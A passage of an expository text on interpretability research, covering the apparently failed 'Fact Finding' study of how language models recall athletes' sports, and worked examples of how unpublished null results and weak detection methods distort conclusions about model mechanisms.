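To measure how much a neuron combines two names, the team took its activity on "Michael Jordan", subtracted its activity in each of the two cases where only one of the names was present, and added its activity when neither was. A neuron that responds only to the full name scores 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, while one that just adds up evidence from the two names scores 0. Most of the score was already in the neurons' inputs, so earlier layers must have done much of the combining.

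These results refuted single-step detokenization and the strict version of hash and lookup. A partial version, in which early layers also store some information about the sport, survived mainly because it was so hard to refute. One experiment seemed to support it, because a "baseball neuron" could still identify baseball players, with an AUROC of about 0.60, after the team removed what each athlete's representation shared with the others. The team later realised that this procedure could leave some shared information behind, so the rival explanation could also account for the result.

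In a later post, Google DeepMind warned of an "endless sequence of ad hoc hypotheses", since each refuted idea left similar ones that were harder to test. It also suggested that the search might have failed because there were no meaningful intermediate steps to find. If the task is pure memorisation, no general rule connects one athlete's sport to another's, and a table of names and sports may be the only explanation.

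The team had also trained toy models to memorise arbitrary labels for pairs of numbers, and found them no easier to interpret. According to a reader who corresponded with the team, they left these experiments out of the write-up because the results were all negative. So even an unusually open report of a failure omitted some null results that would have been especially useful to anyone planning to study memorisation in a toy model.

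Nanda and colleagues recommended treating the early layers as a lookup table and studying how later layers use the facts. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024), a related project already under way, took this approach and found that several independent mechanisms each raise the score of the right answer. Although *Fact Finding* produced no new mechanism, its failure was useful. One of its researchers later wrote that few others had built on it, but that it had helped to turn their own work away from explaining models completely.

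### The effect of unpublished searches

Suppose researchers search for a familiar mechanism in 40 models, 10 of which have it. Their test detects the mechanism in 80% of the models that have it and gives a false alarm in 20% of those that don't.

| | Reported as found | Reported as not found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism present | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Mechanism absent | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 14 | 26 | 40 |

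Only a quarter of the models have the mechanism, and 6 of the 14 positive results are false. If researchers publish only those 14 results, a reader sees 14 successes in 14 searches and may conclude that every model has it.

If they publish all 40, the reader sees a success rate of 35%. Anyone who knows the test's error rates can then estimate how common the mechanism is:

(0.35 − 0.20) ÷ (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.25,

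which is the correct share. The null results are also more reliable than the findings here, since 24 of the 26 are right.

A more severe test would help with only part of this problem. If the false alarm rate fell to 5%, there would be one or two false findings instead of six, and most of the published successes would be true. But readers would still overestimate how common the mechanism is unless the null results were published too.

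### An absent mechanism or a weak method

A null result is informative only if the method would probably have found the mechanism had it been there. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has the mechanism, and her test gives false alarms 5% of the time. A null result lowers her estimate to 5% if the test detects real cases 95% of the time, but only to 39% if it detects them 40% of the time.

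Researchers can estimate the detection rate by planting the mechanism in a network and searching for it. InterpBench, a benchmark that Štefánik and colleagues describe, contains partly artificial transformers with known circuits for this purpose. But a planted mechanism takes the form its designers chose, and a language model might implement the same algorithm less neatly. A method that finds 95% of planted mechanisms may therefore find a much smaller share of those that language models learn.

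A check on the language model itself can reveal some of these failures. In the protocol for months, the comparison with addition counts only if copying between two month questions works first. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* applies a similar rule. When one of its probes failed a basic check, the paper called the result "unscorable" instead of concluding that the model did not hold the intermediate value.

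The choice of inputs matters too. When Li and colleagues removed the attention patterns from their bracket models, accuracy on ordinary strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but the effect on unfamiliar strings was substantial. The models may have had backup mechanisms that worked only on familiar inputs. A researcher who tested only ordinary strings could have concluded that the attention patterns did nothing.
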